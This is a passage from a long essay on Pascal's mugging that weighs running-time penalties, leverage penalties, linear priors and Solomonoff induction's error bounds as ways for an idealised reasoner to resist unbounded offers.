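The mugger can exploit this by offering, instead of more lives, one extra life containing a moment worth 3^^^^3 ordinary lives. An agent that thinks such a moment is possible, and doesn't think it would take long to compute, will pay. So will an agent that values a population of N at N^2, since the terms are then proportional to 2^-L × t. The assumption that a brief, simple computation can't be worth more than a trillion lifetimes is quite plausible, and people who value happy lives equally may readily accept it. But it is a claim about value, and nothing in the theory of priors supports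 it.

### Does running time deserve a penalty?

Yudkowsky gives the main objection in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue between Ashley, a computer scientist new to the subject, and Blaine, an enthusiast for Solomonoff's theory. Blaine points out that each added line of code is chosen from many alternatives. At most one of the resulting hypotheses is true, so they have to share a limited amount of probability. Letting a program run for longer doesn't involve any such choice, so it adds no rival hypotheses that would need a share.

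His example is the astronomers who first suggested that hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies. Critics invoked Occam's razor against them, because galaxies would mean vastly more stars. Blaine thinks the critics were counting the wrong thing. A theory has to pay for new kinds of object, and the galaxies were more of a kind already known. If the theory had required every star to be in one exact place, that would have been a real cost, but it would also have made the program longer. (In an aside, Yudkowsky allows that size might matter after all if the agent has to consider which person it is within the computation, which is the idea behind the leverage penalty.)

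This is a good reason to doubt that running time must carry a penalty, but it doesn't show that a penalty is wrong. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so they must shrink as hypotheses get more complex, but as Ashley notices, this is true for any sensible measure of complexity. Levin complexity is one such measure, since only finitely many programs have a Levin complexity below any given number. The weights 2^-L/t therefore add up to less than 1, just as the weights 2^-L do, and Blaine's argument is compatible with either.

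Schmidhuber's postulate would give us a positive reason to penalise running time if something like his method actually produced our universe, with limited resources. An account of the speed prior on Serious Science, a website where researchers explain their work, assumes that it did. On that account, no physical evidence rules out a finite program that computes the universe's entire history, and we should suppose that the program was chosen according to the speed prior, or one that favours fast programs even more. But this is a hypothesis about where universes come from. An agent that gives it a probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise uses Solomonoff's prior, still puts a tenth of its belief in worlds where running time carries no penalty, and dividing 3^^^^3 by ten does not make it small enough to solve the problem.

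### A million qubits

Blaine's second objection is that the speed prior gives quantum mechanics a probability of practically zero. Physicists suspect that an ordinary computer can't simulate a quantum computer without an exponential slowdown. Simulating a quantum computer with a million qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) might then take around 2^1,000,000 ordinary steps. The prior would penalize a world containing one by a million bits, making it about 10^301,030 times less probable than an equally simple world that is quick to compute. Blaine adds that the prior would similarly penalize laws of physics that let millions of quarks interact inside a folding protein.

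For worlds without quantum mechanics, the penalty is surprisingly mild. Yudkowsky asked in *Pascal’s Mugging* whether he should think the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop would take less space to compute. Under 2^-L/t, cutting the universe from 10^80 atoms to a single atom would save a factor of 10^80 in running time at most, if time is proportional to the number of atoms. That is worth 266 bits. A backdrop that stays convincing through every telescope would need code to work out what each astronomer ought to see, and it is hard to believe that this code would fit into 266 bits. So an agent with this prior could believe in galaxies. It is the exponential cost of quantum mechanics that causes the trouble, because a saving of a million bits can pay for a great deal of scenery. (Per-step failure is much worse here. It gives a universe that takes 1,000 × R steps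 a penalty of over 1,400 bits, and one that takes a million times longer a penalty of over a billion.)

Critics of running-time penalties on LessWrong had made a looser version of this objection. One of them argued that penalizing computation would have made us wrong about many discoveries, because the universe keeps turning out to be larger than we thought. The critic conceded that in one sense nobody can use evidence against a prior, since a prior is what we have before the evidence, but thought that in practice we choose a formal prior in light of a great deal of evidence. The commenter who blamed Solomonoff's prior wanted to see some mathematics, and the million-qubit case provides it.

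One response is to measure running time on a quantum computer instead. Changing the machine alters a program's length by at most a fixed amount, but it can alter the running time exponentially, and a quantum computer can simulate a million qubits quickly. The prior then no longer heavily penalizes quantum mechanics, but only because the machine was chosen after looking at the physics. The change may also bring back the mugging problem, since a quantum computer can quickly put exponentially many different lives into superposition. If each life counts in full, utility is no longer proportional to running time. To prevent this, the agent would have to weight each life by its quantum mechanical probability.

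### Could evidence repay the penalty?

Evidence can overcome a penalty of a million bits, because it can also come in millions of bits. A hypothesis gains one bit over another whenever it gives an observation twice the probability that the other does. Blaine himself says elsewhere in the dialogue that about a megabit of experience can overcome a prior of 2^-1,000,000, and Ashley mentions an estimate that the human visual system passes on about a megabit every second. At that rate, the speed prior would delay our acceptance of quantum mechanics by about a second.

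Evidence favors quantum mechanics over a theory that takes less time to compute only if quantum mechanics predicts that evidence better. A second of ordinary vision contains a million bits, but the faster theory might predict them equally well even if it gets the physics wrong. For most of what we have seen, classical physics plus the approximations that chemists already run on ordinary computers might do well enough.

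Even a working quantum computer might provide less evidence than it seems to. Suppose it factors a 2,048-bit number. If the experimenter made the number by multiplying two primes, a rival program that simulates the experimenter has already computed the factors and can copy them to the display. If nobody knew the factors, the program can find them by classical calculation, which would take about 2^112 steps by the usual estimates. This adds a penalty of 112 bits, so the program remains far more probable than a theory with a penalty of a million bits.

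A better test is to run a random series of quantum operations on all million qubits and measure them. Quantum mechanics makes some strings of results more likely than others, and as far as anyone knows, no fast classical program can compute which. If the rival that needs little computation treats all strings as equally likely, each string favours quantum mechanics by an average of only 0.61 bits in the standard idealised model of these experiments, however many qubits there are. An error-free machine would have to produce about 1.6 million strings to offset the million bits.

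So evidence could in principle overcome the penalty, and the agent could eventually accept quantum mechanics. But until someone builds such a machine, the agent is almost certain that the machine will not work, and it would go on expecting noise for most of the experiment. Most physicists would call that a serious mistake about the world. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that a variant of the speed prior can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time (growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input). If quantum mechanics is as hard to simulate as physicists suspect, that guarantee doesn't cover it.

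### What happens if the agent is convinced

Suppose the evidence does come in, and the agent now believes that computing its world takes t0 steps, where t0 is about 2^1,000,000. The mugger arrives. His story is 1,000 bits longer than the ordinary one, and it needs the same t0 steps for our world plus s steps for each of N victims. Compared with the ordinary story, its probability is 2^-1000 × t0/(t0 + sN), and the expected number of lives at stake is:

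2^-1000 × N × t0/(t0 + sN)

As N grows, this approaches 2^-1000 × t0/s. The penalty still caps the mugger's offer, but the cap is proportional to the running time of the world the agent already believes in. In a classical world that takes little computation to run, t0/s might be 10^100. The cap is then 10^-201 of a life, and the agent keeps its money. If t0 is 2^1,000,000, the cap exceeds 10^300,000 lives even allowing 10^50 steps for each simulated person, and the agent pays.

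This is consistent with the proof that expected utility is finite. The limit was c/w, and w is tiny when only programs with very long running times can explain the agent's evidence. The agent would escape the mugging if simulating a single person also took about 2^1,000,000 steps, but the mugger needs only a classical simulation that the agent accepts as a person. Unless that simulation takes about as many steps, the speed prior protects the agent only while it disbelieves in large-scale quantum computation, which seems to me poor protection.

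### A reasoner with limited resources

Another reason to penalize running time is that real agents can't run programs forever. The commenter gjm makes this point under Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), the LessWrong copy of the same dialogue. An agent could approximate Solomonoff induction by trying every program up to N bits long for N steps and then increasing N. But it would never know how close it was, because some short program that hasn't printed anything yet might predict best. If computations that take longer are less probable, the agent can bound its error. Under 2^-L/t, all the programs that run for more than T steps have a total weight of at most 1/T, so an agent that stops after T steps knows the most it can have left out.

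Accounting for running time helps only in principle. Gjm says that any version of this would be absurdly impractical, and Filan and colleagues show that their speed prior takes doubly exponential time to compute in general and can't be computed in polynomial time.

The limit on error also doesn't carry over from predictions to expected utilities. If utility is ct for every program that halts and zero for the rest, the expected utility before rescaling is c times the sum of 2^-L over all programs that halt. That sum is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Gregory Chaitin proved that no program can compute this probability to arbitrary accuracy, so the agent has a finite expected utility that it can't calculate. The agent could calculate it if utility grew more slowly, for instance as c√t, because the programs it left out would then contribute at most c/√T.

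An agent's shortage of computing power doesn't show that the mugger, whose computer is supposed to be somewhere else, lacks the power to carry out the threat. The agent can be mugged without simulating 3^^^^3 people. It only needs to understand the notation and see that the number is larger than 2^1000, which takes a few lines of reasoning. An agent that ignored every world it couldn't simulate would also have to ignore the weather, since it can't simulate every molecule of air. It forecasts rain from a short description, and it can assess the mugger's threat in the same way. Gjm finds it only "kinda plausible" that we should regard computations that need a lot of computing power as less probable. The argument from limited resources gives an agent a practical motive for doing so, but no evidence that worlds requiring such computations are rare.

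## Priors that fall as the stakes rise

A leverage penalty depends on how unusual the agent's position in a world would have to be, whereas a running-time penalty depends on how much computation that world needs. The economist Robin Hanson suggested the leverage penalty in 2007, in response to Yudkowsky's first post. He thought we might assume that worlds where many people get hurt have little to do with what any random person claims to be able to do.

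The pseudonymous writer Gwern explains the suggestion in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* with a mugger who threatens 20 quadrillion people. If the mugger is telling the truth, the agent has power over more lives than Hitler, Stalin, Napoleon and Mao had together, and none of the 20 quadrillion meets such a mugger. The agent's chance of being the one person who does is then about 1 in 20 quadrillion, which cancels out the number of lives at stake.

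### How the stakes cancel

Suppose the mugger tells a story in which N people exist and one of them decides what happens to the rest, and the story has a prior probability of 2^-K. If the story is true, the agent has a 1/N chance of being the person who decides, so the probability that both are true is 2^-K/N. Multiplying by N lives gives an expected 2^-K lives at stake, however large N is. If K is 1,000, that is about 10^-301 of a life.

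Evidence that is B times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying raises the expected value to about B × 2^-K lives. So he can raise the expected value by offering better evidence, but not by naming a larger number.

Some LessWrong commenters think a prior that falls as the stakes rise is just ordinary probability, not a penalty. They compare it to a lottery, where your chance of winning is lower than the chance that somebody wins.

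The argument also works if there are many muggers. *Pascal's Muggle* assumes that at most ten occasions settle how any person's life goes, and that at most ten people share the responsibility each time. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 deciders, so a world of M people contains at most 100M pairs of decider and affected person. Someone who decides the fate of X people accounts for X of these pairs. At most 100M/X people can therefore have that much influence, so a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

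Gwern points out that this argument fails if there are infinitely many people. The first person could decide the fate of the first X people, the second person the fate of the next X, and so on. Everybody would then have enormous influence, although nobody's fate would depend on more than one decision. Yudkowsky limits his argument to finite worlds and suspects that infinity is the real source of the problem. But cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, so this restriction leaves a substantial gap.

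Gwern also objects that the penalty would make us absurdly pessimistic about global warming. If trillions of future people will live with the results, our prior that humanity could do anything about it would have to be one in trillions. This objection is weaker, because the penalty applies only to the prior. Overcoming a prior of one in a trillion takes about 40 bits of evidence, and we have far more than that about when and where we live.

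In a larger case, Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we can reach might support 10^80 centuries of life, all depending on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10^-68, a penalty of 226 bits. But if things are as they seem, only early humans have experiences like ours, so looking around the room gives us enough evidence to overcome the penalty, even with stakes the size of the known universe.

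A leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. If the probability of saving N lives is exactly 1/N, each offer saves one life in expectation, which is a good return on five dollars. Yudkowsky's agent asks the mugger to save 3^^^3/500 lives for a penny instead. The probability is now 500/3^^^3, so the penny also buys one expected life. Infinitely many values of N each contribute one life, so the expected utility diverges. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the complexity penalty too. Each hypothesis of complexity K then contributes about 2^-K lives, and these contributions have a finite sum.

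### The sky opens

The title of the 2013 post refers to an agent who, like a Muggle in the Harry Potter books, can't recognise magic. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the agent refuses because it gives his claim a probability of about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes, and people in the street scream as a gap opens in the sky, showing him at a keyboard beside a button that will save everyone. The agent accepts that he may well be a Matrix Lord, but still refuses to pay.

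It has no choice, given its prior. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. For 3^^^3 lives, the number of bits is itself roughly a tower of threes, only one layer shorter than 3^^^3. Yudkowsky allows a person a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with at least a one in a trillion chance of error in each bit. He concludes that no human being could ever receive evidence stronger than 10^(10^26) to 1. (His assumptions actually give a limit nearer 10^(4 × 10^16), but either figure is negligible beside 3^^^3.)

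The penalty is more reasonable than it sounds. If 3^^^3 people exist, a vast number of them will hallucinate this exact encounter with the mugger because their neurons misfire at random, and only one is really in it. So even an agent that accepts the rest of the mugger's story should think it is probably one of those hallucinating. Yudkowsky describes the penalty as a requirement of consistency, under which anyone who believes they have extraordinary influence must also believe that their experiences are at least as rare as that influence.

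The agent's reasoning is harder to excuse in his next example. The agent works at a physics institute, and a colleague has found simple equations for dark energy that exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and everyone alive today could affect whether those people ever exist, because we might destroy ourselves first. The agent therefore tells her that her equations must be wrong.

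A more careful agent could accept the equations and deny only that a googolplex lives depend on people living today. It would prefer whichever denial requires the fewest bits. A coincidental match with that much data might require billions of bits, whereas an unknown obstacle to using dark energy might require ten. So the agent would accept the physics and become practically certain that the googolplex people will never exist. This resembles the doomsday argument, which treats our early place in history as evidence that history will be short. Although the agent keeps the physics, no discovery could change its certainty about the future.

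### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky noticed that the agent might pay even though it can't believe the mugger. Suppose the agent sees the sky open, having thought there was less than a one in a billion chance of seeing that happen that day. Bayes's rule then raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/3^^^3 to at least 10^9/3^^^3. With 3^^^3 lives at stake, paying saves at least a billion lives in expectation, so the agent hands over five dollars while remaining all but certain that the mugger is lying. It would do the same if he offered 3^^^4 lives.

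Yudkowsky preferred this to the agent who ignores the sky, but found it suspiciously clever. The result also depends on using the leverage penalty alone. If we add a complexity penalty of 1,000 bits, which his final proposal might well impose, the billion lives shrink to about 10^-292 of a life. The mugger would need more than 1,000 bits of evidence to offset that penalty, which is very hard to supply because the agent could be hallucinating. If one person in 10^20 would hallucinate such a scene, seeing it can't favor the mugger by more than about 10^20 to 1. An agent with both penalties may therefore keep its money even after seeing the sky burn.

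Another reply is that one bit of data can provide many bits of evidence, because probability theory lets an agent assign any probability to a single observation. If the agent had thought that the sky had only a 1/3^^^3 chance of opening unless the mugger was honest, seeing it open would have been enough to convince it. This reply is coherent, but it requires the agent to be almost infinitely sure that it couldn't be dreaming, drugged or insane, which is no more reasonable than being almost infinitely sure that the mugger is lying.

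Yudkowsky says he would react differently. If the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, pay the five dollars and listen carefully to what the mugger said about probability. He compares this to giving a theorem a 50 per cent chance of being true until somebody shows you a lemma that makes the proof obvious. You then realise that your earlier probability didn't reflect what your axioms implied.

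The mugger can reasonably reply that if the agent would take him seriously after the sky opened, it should already give his story a probability high enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky refuses to assign that probability until he actually sees such evidence. He admits that this is incoherent, but thinks it acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power.

Alex Mennen argues against the leverage penalty in two LessWrong posts, the later titled *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*. He thinks the comparison with mathematics fails because the agent has already worked out how it would respond if the sky opened. Suppose the agent gives the sky a one in a trillion chance of opening, and would then give the mugger a one in a thousand chance of being honest. It must now give the mugger at least a 10^-12 × 10^-3 = 10^-15 chance of being honest. Multiplying 10^-15 by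 3^^^3 still gives an unimaginably large number, so the penalty no longer offsets the stakes.

Mennen also proposes a test in which, once the sky is open, the mugger adds that if he was telling the truth about the 3^^^3 lives, some unlikely proposition is also true. The agent later gets a chance to bet on that proposition. Most of us would consider betting if the odds were good enough. An agent that believed in the leverage penalty would ignore the tip, because it would still be certain that the mugger wasn't telling the truth about the lives.

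I find this convincing as a point about what people believe, though it doesn't refute an agent that accepts the penalty and stubbornly ignores the tip. It does mean Yudkowsky can't both apply the penalty now and sensibly change his mind later. His own reaction to the burning sky suggests that he doesn't really hold the prior he recommends.

### Bystanders

Bystanders in the street see the sky open too. They aren't being asked to decide anything, so a penalty on influence seems not to apply to them. Commenters on the post asked whether bystanders could therefore believe the mugger while his victim couldn't. If so, a bystander who stepped forward to help might have to stop believing what he had just seen.

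The prior should penalize location, meaning which person one is, instead of influence. Suppose there are 20 bystanders. In the mugger's world of N people, the chance of being a bystander is 20/N and the chance of being the victim is 1/N. In an ordinary world of M people where the mugger is a fraud, the chances are 20/M and 1/M. Both chances are smaller in the mugger's world by the same factor, N/M, so the bystanders and the victim should agree about the mugger. Someone watching on television should agree too, provided the broadcast doesn't reach the N people whose lives are at stake.

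This makes the penalty more plausible, because it no longer depends on how much good the agent could do. But the penalty then applies only if most people in the mugger's world are somewhere else, having different experiences, so the mugger can try to avoid the penalty by telling a story in which they aren't.

### Long lives, dust specks and paperclips

The mugger could threaten to make one person suffer for a very long time, for example by giving you an immortality drug and keeping you tied up in a spaceship for 3^^^3 years. Because this affects only one person, a penalty based on the number of people affected would not apply.

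Yudkowsky says we could also apply his argument to causal nodes instead of people. Causal nodes are the separate events in a world's network of causes and effects. A life of 3^^^3 years contains at least 3^^^3 moments, and only a few of them come before the decision that determines all the others. The chance that the present moment is one of those few is roughly 1/3^^^3, and this cancels the stakes as before.

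One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* tried to avoid this with a scenario in which influence is common. The mugger runs simulations of human civilisation one after another and makes the same offer to a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets the offer, so being one of them is not very surprising.

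But each simulation receives a speck for every refusal in the googolplex simulations before it. If each has a few billion people, the average person gets about a googolplex specks divided by ten billion, which is still practically a googolplex. The story is therefore about people whose eyes fill with dust forever, and it avoids the penalty only if a single life can be almost infinitely bad. Otherwise, the extra specks stop mattering long before there are a googolplex of them. Yudkowsky's limit of ten important decisions per life excludes almost infinitely bad lives by assumption.

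The same assumption matters when he counts nodes. The penalty keeps the expected utility finite if no node can be worth more than some fixed amount, but it doesn't help if the mugger can offer one brief moment worth 3^^^^3 ordinary lives. A penalty on running time had the same problem.

Another difficulty is that the agent might not care about people. Commenters gave the example of an artificial agent that values only paperclips and is offered 3^^^^3 of them. A penalty on the number of people has no effect on this offer. A penalty on the number of nodes does, as long as each paperclip contains at least one, but the agent must then reason as though it might have been part of a paperclip. This is strange because paperclips can't think. If the agent considers only the possibility of being some other thinking thing, it may be the only thinking thing in the mugger's world, in which case there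 is no penalty.

Yudkowsky sketches a picture of reality that would justify counting nodes. In this picture, every possible program is a real universe with a share of existence equal to 2^-K, and each universe divides its share equally among its nodes. This resembles dividing by running time, except that a larger universe isn't penalized if it has proportionally more people in our position. If a universe is a thousand times larger, each node gets a thousandth as much, but if it also has a thousand times as many people in our position, their total share is unchanged. So the agent isn't biased against distant galaxies just because they make the universe bigger. Yudkowsky offers the picture to show that the two penalties are consistent with each other, without claiming that it is true. He called his solution weak even by his own standards, and later changed his description of the problem from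 "semi-open" to "wide-open".

### Choosing a policy in advance

Mennen's other argument avoids the question of which person you are. In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that would have the best results before taking its observations into account, and then follows it. Mennen imagines that there are 3^^^3 copies of you and that a Matrix Lord, disguised as an ordinary person, approaches one of them. If that copy refuses to pay, he kills all the others, who never experience anything like this. The story is very improbable, but an agent choosing a policy for all its copies doesn't multiply by the 1/3^^^3 chance of being the one he approaches, so a policy of paying looks enormously valuable.

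*more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* reports the objection that there might instead be 3^^^3 copies of you and no Matrix Lords, with ordinary liars approaching some of the copies at the usual rate. This scenario is much more probable than Mennen's story, and in it a policy of paying wastes a vast amount of money.

To put the objection in symbols, let P1 be the probability of Mennen's story with N copies and P2 the probability of the rival story with the same number. Let f be the fraction of copies who meet a liar, and c the value of five dollars in lives. A policy of paying gains P1 × N lives and loses P2 × f × N × c. The N cancels, so the agent should pay only if P1/P2 is greater than f × c. If one copy in a million meets a liar and five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, f × c is 10^-9. If the Matrix Lord adds 1,000 bits to the story, P1/P2 is about 10^-301,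 and the agent should refuse.

So an updateless agent can refuse for much the same reason as an agent with a leverage penalty, without assigning anything a probability of 1/3^^^3. But this works only if we compare stories with equal numbers of copies. Summed over all values of N, the gains and the losses are both infinite, so the objection gives the agent a reason to refuse the mugger but doesn't make expected utility converge.

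The same comparison helps with a dispute in anthropics, the study of what we can infer from our own existence. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which says that your existence makes worlds with more observers proportionally more likely. This multiplies the probability of the mugger's world by N and seems to cancel the leverage penalty. But it also multiplies by N the probability of a world with N people and no Matrix Lord, where f × N of them meet liars. Someone who has just met a mugger is then far more likely to be one of the people meeting a liar, and the factor of 1/N returns.

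There is also a practical argument for refusing in the alley and paying once the sky opens, which is what most people say they would do. An agent that pays for a story alone rewards anyone who tells it, and will soon meet more people telling it. Someone who can tear the sky open has easier ways of getting five dollars, so he has less reason to lie. But this argument can't outweigh 3^^^3 lives on its own, because all the con artists on Earth could never do that much damage. It becomes strong enough only if the agent also counts the losses of everyone in the mugger's enormous world who reasons as it does, which is the same cancellation as before.

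### Karnofsky's prior over actions

In the 2011 blog post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a prior over how much good an action does. He argued that we should treat an estimate as a measurement with some error and combine it with what we already know about how effective such actions usually are. He was mainly concerned with charities that claimed huge benefits based on rough calculations, but he also applied his method to Pascal's mugging.

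Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of s, the adjusted estimate is X/(1 + s^2). If s is 1, we should halve the estimate. If s equals X, the adjusted estimate is X/(1 + X^2). An estimate of 10 then falls to about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001, so a mugger who offers more lowers the adjusted value of his offer.

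This prior has a justification that doesn't depend on the mugger, because we have plenty of experience of how much good donations do. But that experience covers the middle of the curve, and the mugging depends on the extreme tail. A bell curve gives an action 100 standard deviations above the mean a probability of about 10^-2,174. An agent with this prior would resist evidence even more than Yudkowsky's Muggle does, including in cases that have nothing to do with magic, since a few people really have done far more than 100 times as much good as is typical.

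We could apply the bell curve to orders of magnitude instead, giving a log-normal distribution. Suppose the prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of ten orders of magnitude. An estimate of X then has an adjusted median of the 101st root of X. That is a drastic correction for ordinary charities, but the 101st root of 3^^^^3 is still far too large to write down. The method stops the mugger only if the possible error grows with the size of his claim. That is reasonable, since he can say any number he likes, but then the correction depends largely on our distrust of what he says and not on the prior alone.

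### Gwern's linear prior

Gwern considers three kinds of prior, according to whether the probability of a reward falls more slowly than the reward grows, at the same rate, or faster. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can always succeed by raising his offer. Gwern prefers a prior that falls at the same rate, so that a reward of R has a probability of c/R for some constant c. Every offer then has an expected value of c, so an agent that refuses to pay twenty dollars for a small reward will also refuse for a large one.

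A prior that falls as the stakes rise works only if the agent hears the offer before naming a probability, which Bostrom's Pascal didn't do. Gwern argues that Pascal couldn't have given a probability at all. The mugger might behave like any computer program, so working out how often muggers keep their promises is like working out what fraction of programs halt, which no program can compute exactly. But Pascal only needed a rough estimate, and people roughly estimate uncomputable quantities whenever they approximate Solomonoff induction.

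Gwern prefers a linear prior to a steeper one because dividing up an offer shouldn't change the agent's answer. Instead of asking for twenty dollars at once, the mugger could ask for a penny 2,000 times and offer a 2,000th of the reward each time. With a steeper prior, the agent might accept all the small offers and reject the large one, although the total price and the total reward are the same.

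A linear prior has the same fault. Let c be one dollar. The agent rejects the single offer, because it would pay twenty dollars for an expected return of one. But if it judges the small offers separately, it accepts all 2,000, because each costs a penny and has an expected return of one dollar. The agent would treat the divided offer and the single offer alike only if its probability didn't depend on the reward, and then the mugger could always win by promising more.

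So the argument from dividing offers doesn't justify the linear prior. Hanson's argument could justify a similar prior when the reward is lives saved, because few people can be in a position to save very many. It doesn't extend to Gwern's own example, where the mugger promises money, because counting people gives no reason to rule out one person being very rich.

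## The case that the prior is sound and its use is at fault

Running-time penalties, leverage penalties and linear priors all change the agent's probabilities. Another view is that the probabilities were already sound. On this view, Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction and predicts extremely well, so if an agent does something absurd after multiplying its forecasts by unbounded utilities, the fault is in the multiplication. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* defended the method the same way in a dispute about copied observers, saying it is only supposed to predict future sensory input, "not answer decision theory problems".

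The defence requires that beliefs be separable from choices. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making. If so, we could replace the part that makes decisions and keep the part that makes forecasts.

### An argument between two commenters

In 2015, two LessWrong commenters argued over whether the prior is at fault. Their exchange was under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post that proposes ignoring any probability too small to matter within a lifetime. One commenter defended the prior and objected to giving the mugger's claim a probability of around 1/3^^^3, because an agent that did so could never accept a theory of physics that allowed very large computers. The other saw no reason to worry about theories that nobody has, and added that if a model of the world and a utility function together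 give undefined expectations, at least one of them must be broken.

The defender agreed that something was broken, but argued that Solomonoff induction should give sensible predictions, and that if these make an agent do weird things, the problem is in its decision procedure rather than the prior. The critic answered that the predictions themselves are already a problem. Anyone who uses Solomonoff induction to predict an arbitrary whole number, or any other quantity without an upper limit, gets an undefined expectation, whether or not anybody values that quantity. The defender replied that probabilities are bounded, so Solomonoff induction by itself still gives defined predictions. The critic accepted this but didn't see its relevance.

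### Is an expectation a prediction?

The critic is right about the mathematics. An agent forecasting how many people a census will count in the year 3000 might give a 50 per cent chance to fewer than 10 billion and a 99 per cent chance to fewer than a trillion. The expected number is still infinite, because numbers like 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3 have very short descriptions.

The probabilities are a complete forecast even before we calculate an expectation from them. We can bet on them and compare them with what happens. Some distributions have no expectation, and statisticians don't regard them as defective for that reason. One example is the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, which has a median of 0 and half of its probability between -1 and 1.

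If we want a single number instead, the right one depends on how bad different errors are. The mean is the best guess if the loss is the square of the error, and the median is best if the loss is proportional to the size of the error. Choosing the mean therefore involves choosing a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. So taking an expectation is already a way of using a prediction, and the defender was right to distinguish the prediction from its use.

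The critic's reply still has some force. The expectation is infinite because the agent assigns so much probability to enormous numbers, and this is a belief about the world. Somebody with no decision to make could reasonably doubt that the chance of the census counting 3^^^3 people is even 2^-1000. So the defender needs a reason to trust these probabilities, and the obvious candidate is the proof that Solomonoff induction predicts well.

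### What the proof guarantees

Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, sets out the two main results. One is a property called dominance. Solomonoff's predictor, M, is a weighted average of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every sequence of observations. Up to a constant factor,

M(x) = the sum over all hypotheses ν of 2^-K(ν) × ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to the sequence x, and K(ν) is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. If μ is the true hypothesis, and it is computable, then

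M(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) × μ(x)

If the true distribution has a complexity of 1,000 bits, M gives every sequence, however long, at least 2^-1000 times its true probability.

Dominance limits how often the agent can be wrong. Suppose the world is deterministic, so the true hypothesis gives a probability of 1 to the sequence of bits that actually occurs. M must then give that sequence a probability of at least 2^-1000. M's probability for the sequence is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each successive bit. Each time the agent gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves. This can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the agent predicts forever.

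Solomonoff's error bound, which he published in 1978, covers random worlds too. By dominance, the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is never more than K(μ) × ln 2. The average of this logarithm equals the sum, over all steps, of the expected relative entropy between the true probabilities and the agent's. Relative entropy is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and for a single bit it is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities (Pinsker's inequality). Dividing by two gives the bound:

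total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Hutter's version of the bound adds a constant that depends on the machine. Ignoring that constant, if the true distribution takes 1,000 bits to describe, the agent's total squared error over the whole future is at most about 347 on average. Its probabilities can therefore be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 34,700 steps on average, so they must eventually stay close to the true ones.

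This is an impressive result for a method that assumes only that the world is computable. A version of it holds even without that assumption. Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures loss by the negative logarithm of the probability given to each observed bit. On any sequence, a weighted average of predictors loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than a predictor with weight w.

Utility doesn't appear in any of these results. The error bound limits a sum of squared differences in probability, and a single step can add at most 1 to that sum, whether a penny or 3^^^^3 lives depend on the step.

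### How little this says about the mugger

An agent that wrongly gives the mugger a probability of 2^-1000 makes a squared error of 2^-2000, or about 10^-602. It could make this mistake 10^600 times and add less than 0.01 to its total squared error. The bound therefore barely constrains the probabilities that matter in a mugging.

Sterkenburg also argues that dominance explains the agent's reliability, and that it is unclear what the preference for simple hypotheses adds. Any positive weights that total at most 1 give an error bound of (ln 2 / 2) × log2(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis.

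The bound is compatible with nearly any weight for the mugger's story. Suppose the true hypothesis is the ordinary one, in which he is lying. Reducing the weight of his story from 2^-1000 to 1/3^^^^3 would leave w, and therefore the bound, unchanged. Raising it to 1/2 and halving all the other weights would loosen the bound by just 0.35.

Reducing the weight is a disadvantage only if the mugger is honest. The error bound for his world would then be about 0.35 × log2(3^^^^3), which allows more mistakes than anyone could ever make. Yudkowsky's Muggle is in this position when he watches the sky open and still can't believe what he is told.

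### Changing the universal machine

Solomonoff's scheme leaves some of this freedom in the choice of universal machine. Suppose each of two machines can run the other's programs after reading a 300-bit translator. The complexity of a hypothesis can then differ between them by up to 300 bits, and its prior probability by a factor of up to 2^300, or about 10^90. The error bound differs by at most 300 × 0.347, or about 104. Sterkenburg points out that if we are free to choose the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give to a particular sequence "can be literally anything".

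The choice of machine can determine whether the agent pays, even though a factor of 10^90 is tiny compared with 3^^^^3. The agent pays only if the deaths are more probable after a refusal than after a payment. Suppose that on one machine the story in which the mugger kills after a refusal is 20 bits shorter than the one in which he kills after a payment. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the agent pays. On the other machine the second story could easily be the shorter one, and then the agent refuses. The two agents have the same evidence and utilities, and if nobody ever observes the victims, they need not differ in what they expect to see.

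The usual response is that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence comes in. Neth calls this the convergence reply in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). After a long run of zeros, an agent using one machine might expect another zero, while an agent using a less natural machine expects a one. As data accumulates, the largest difference between their probabilities across all events almost surely approaches zero.

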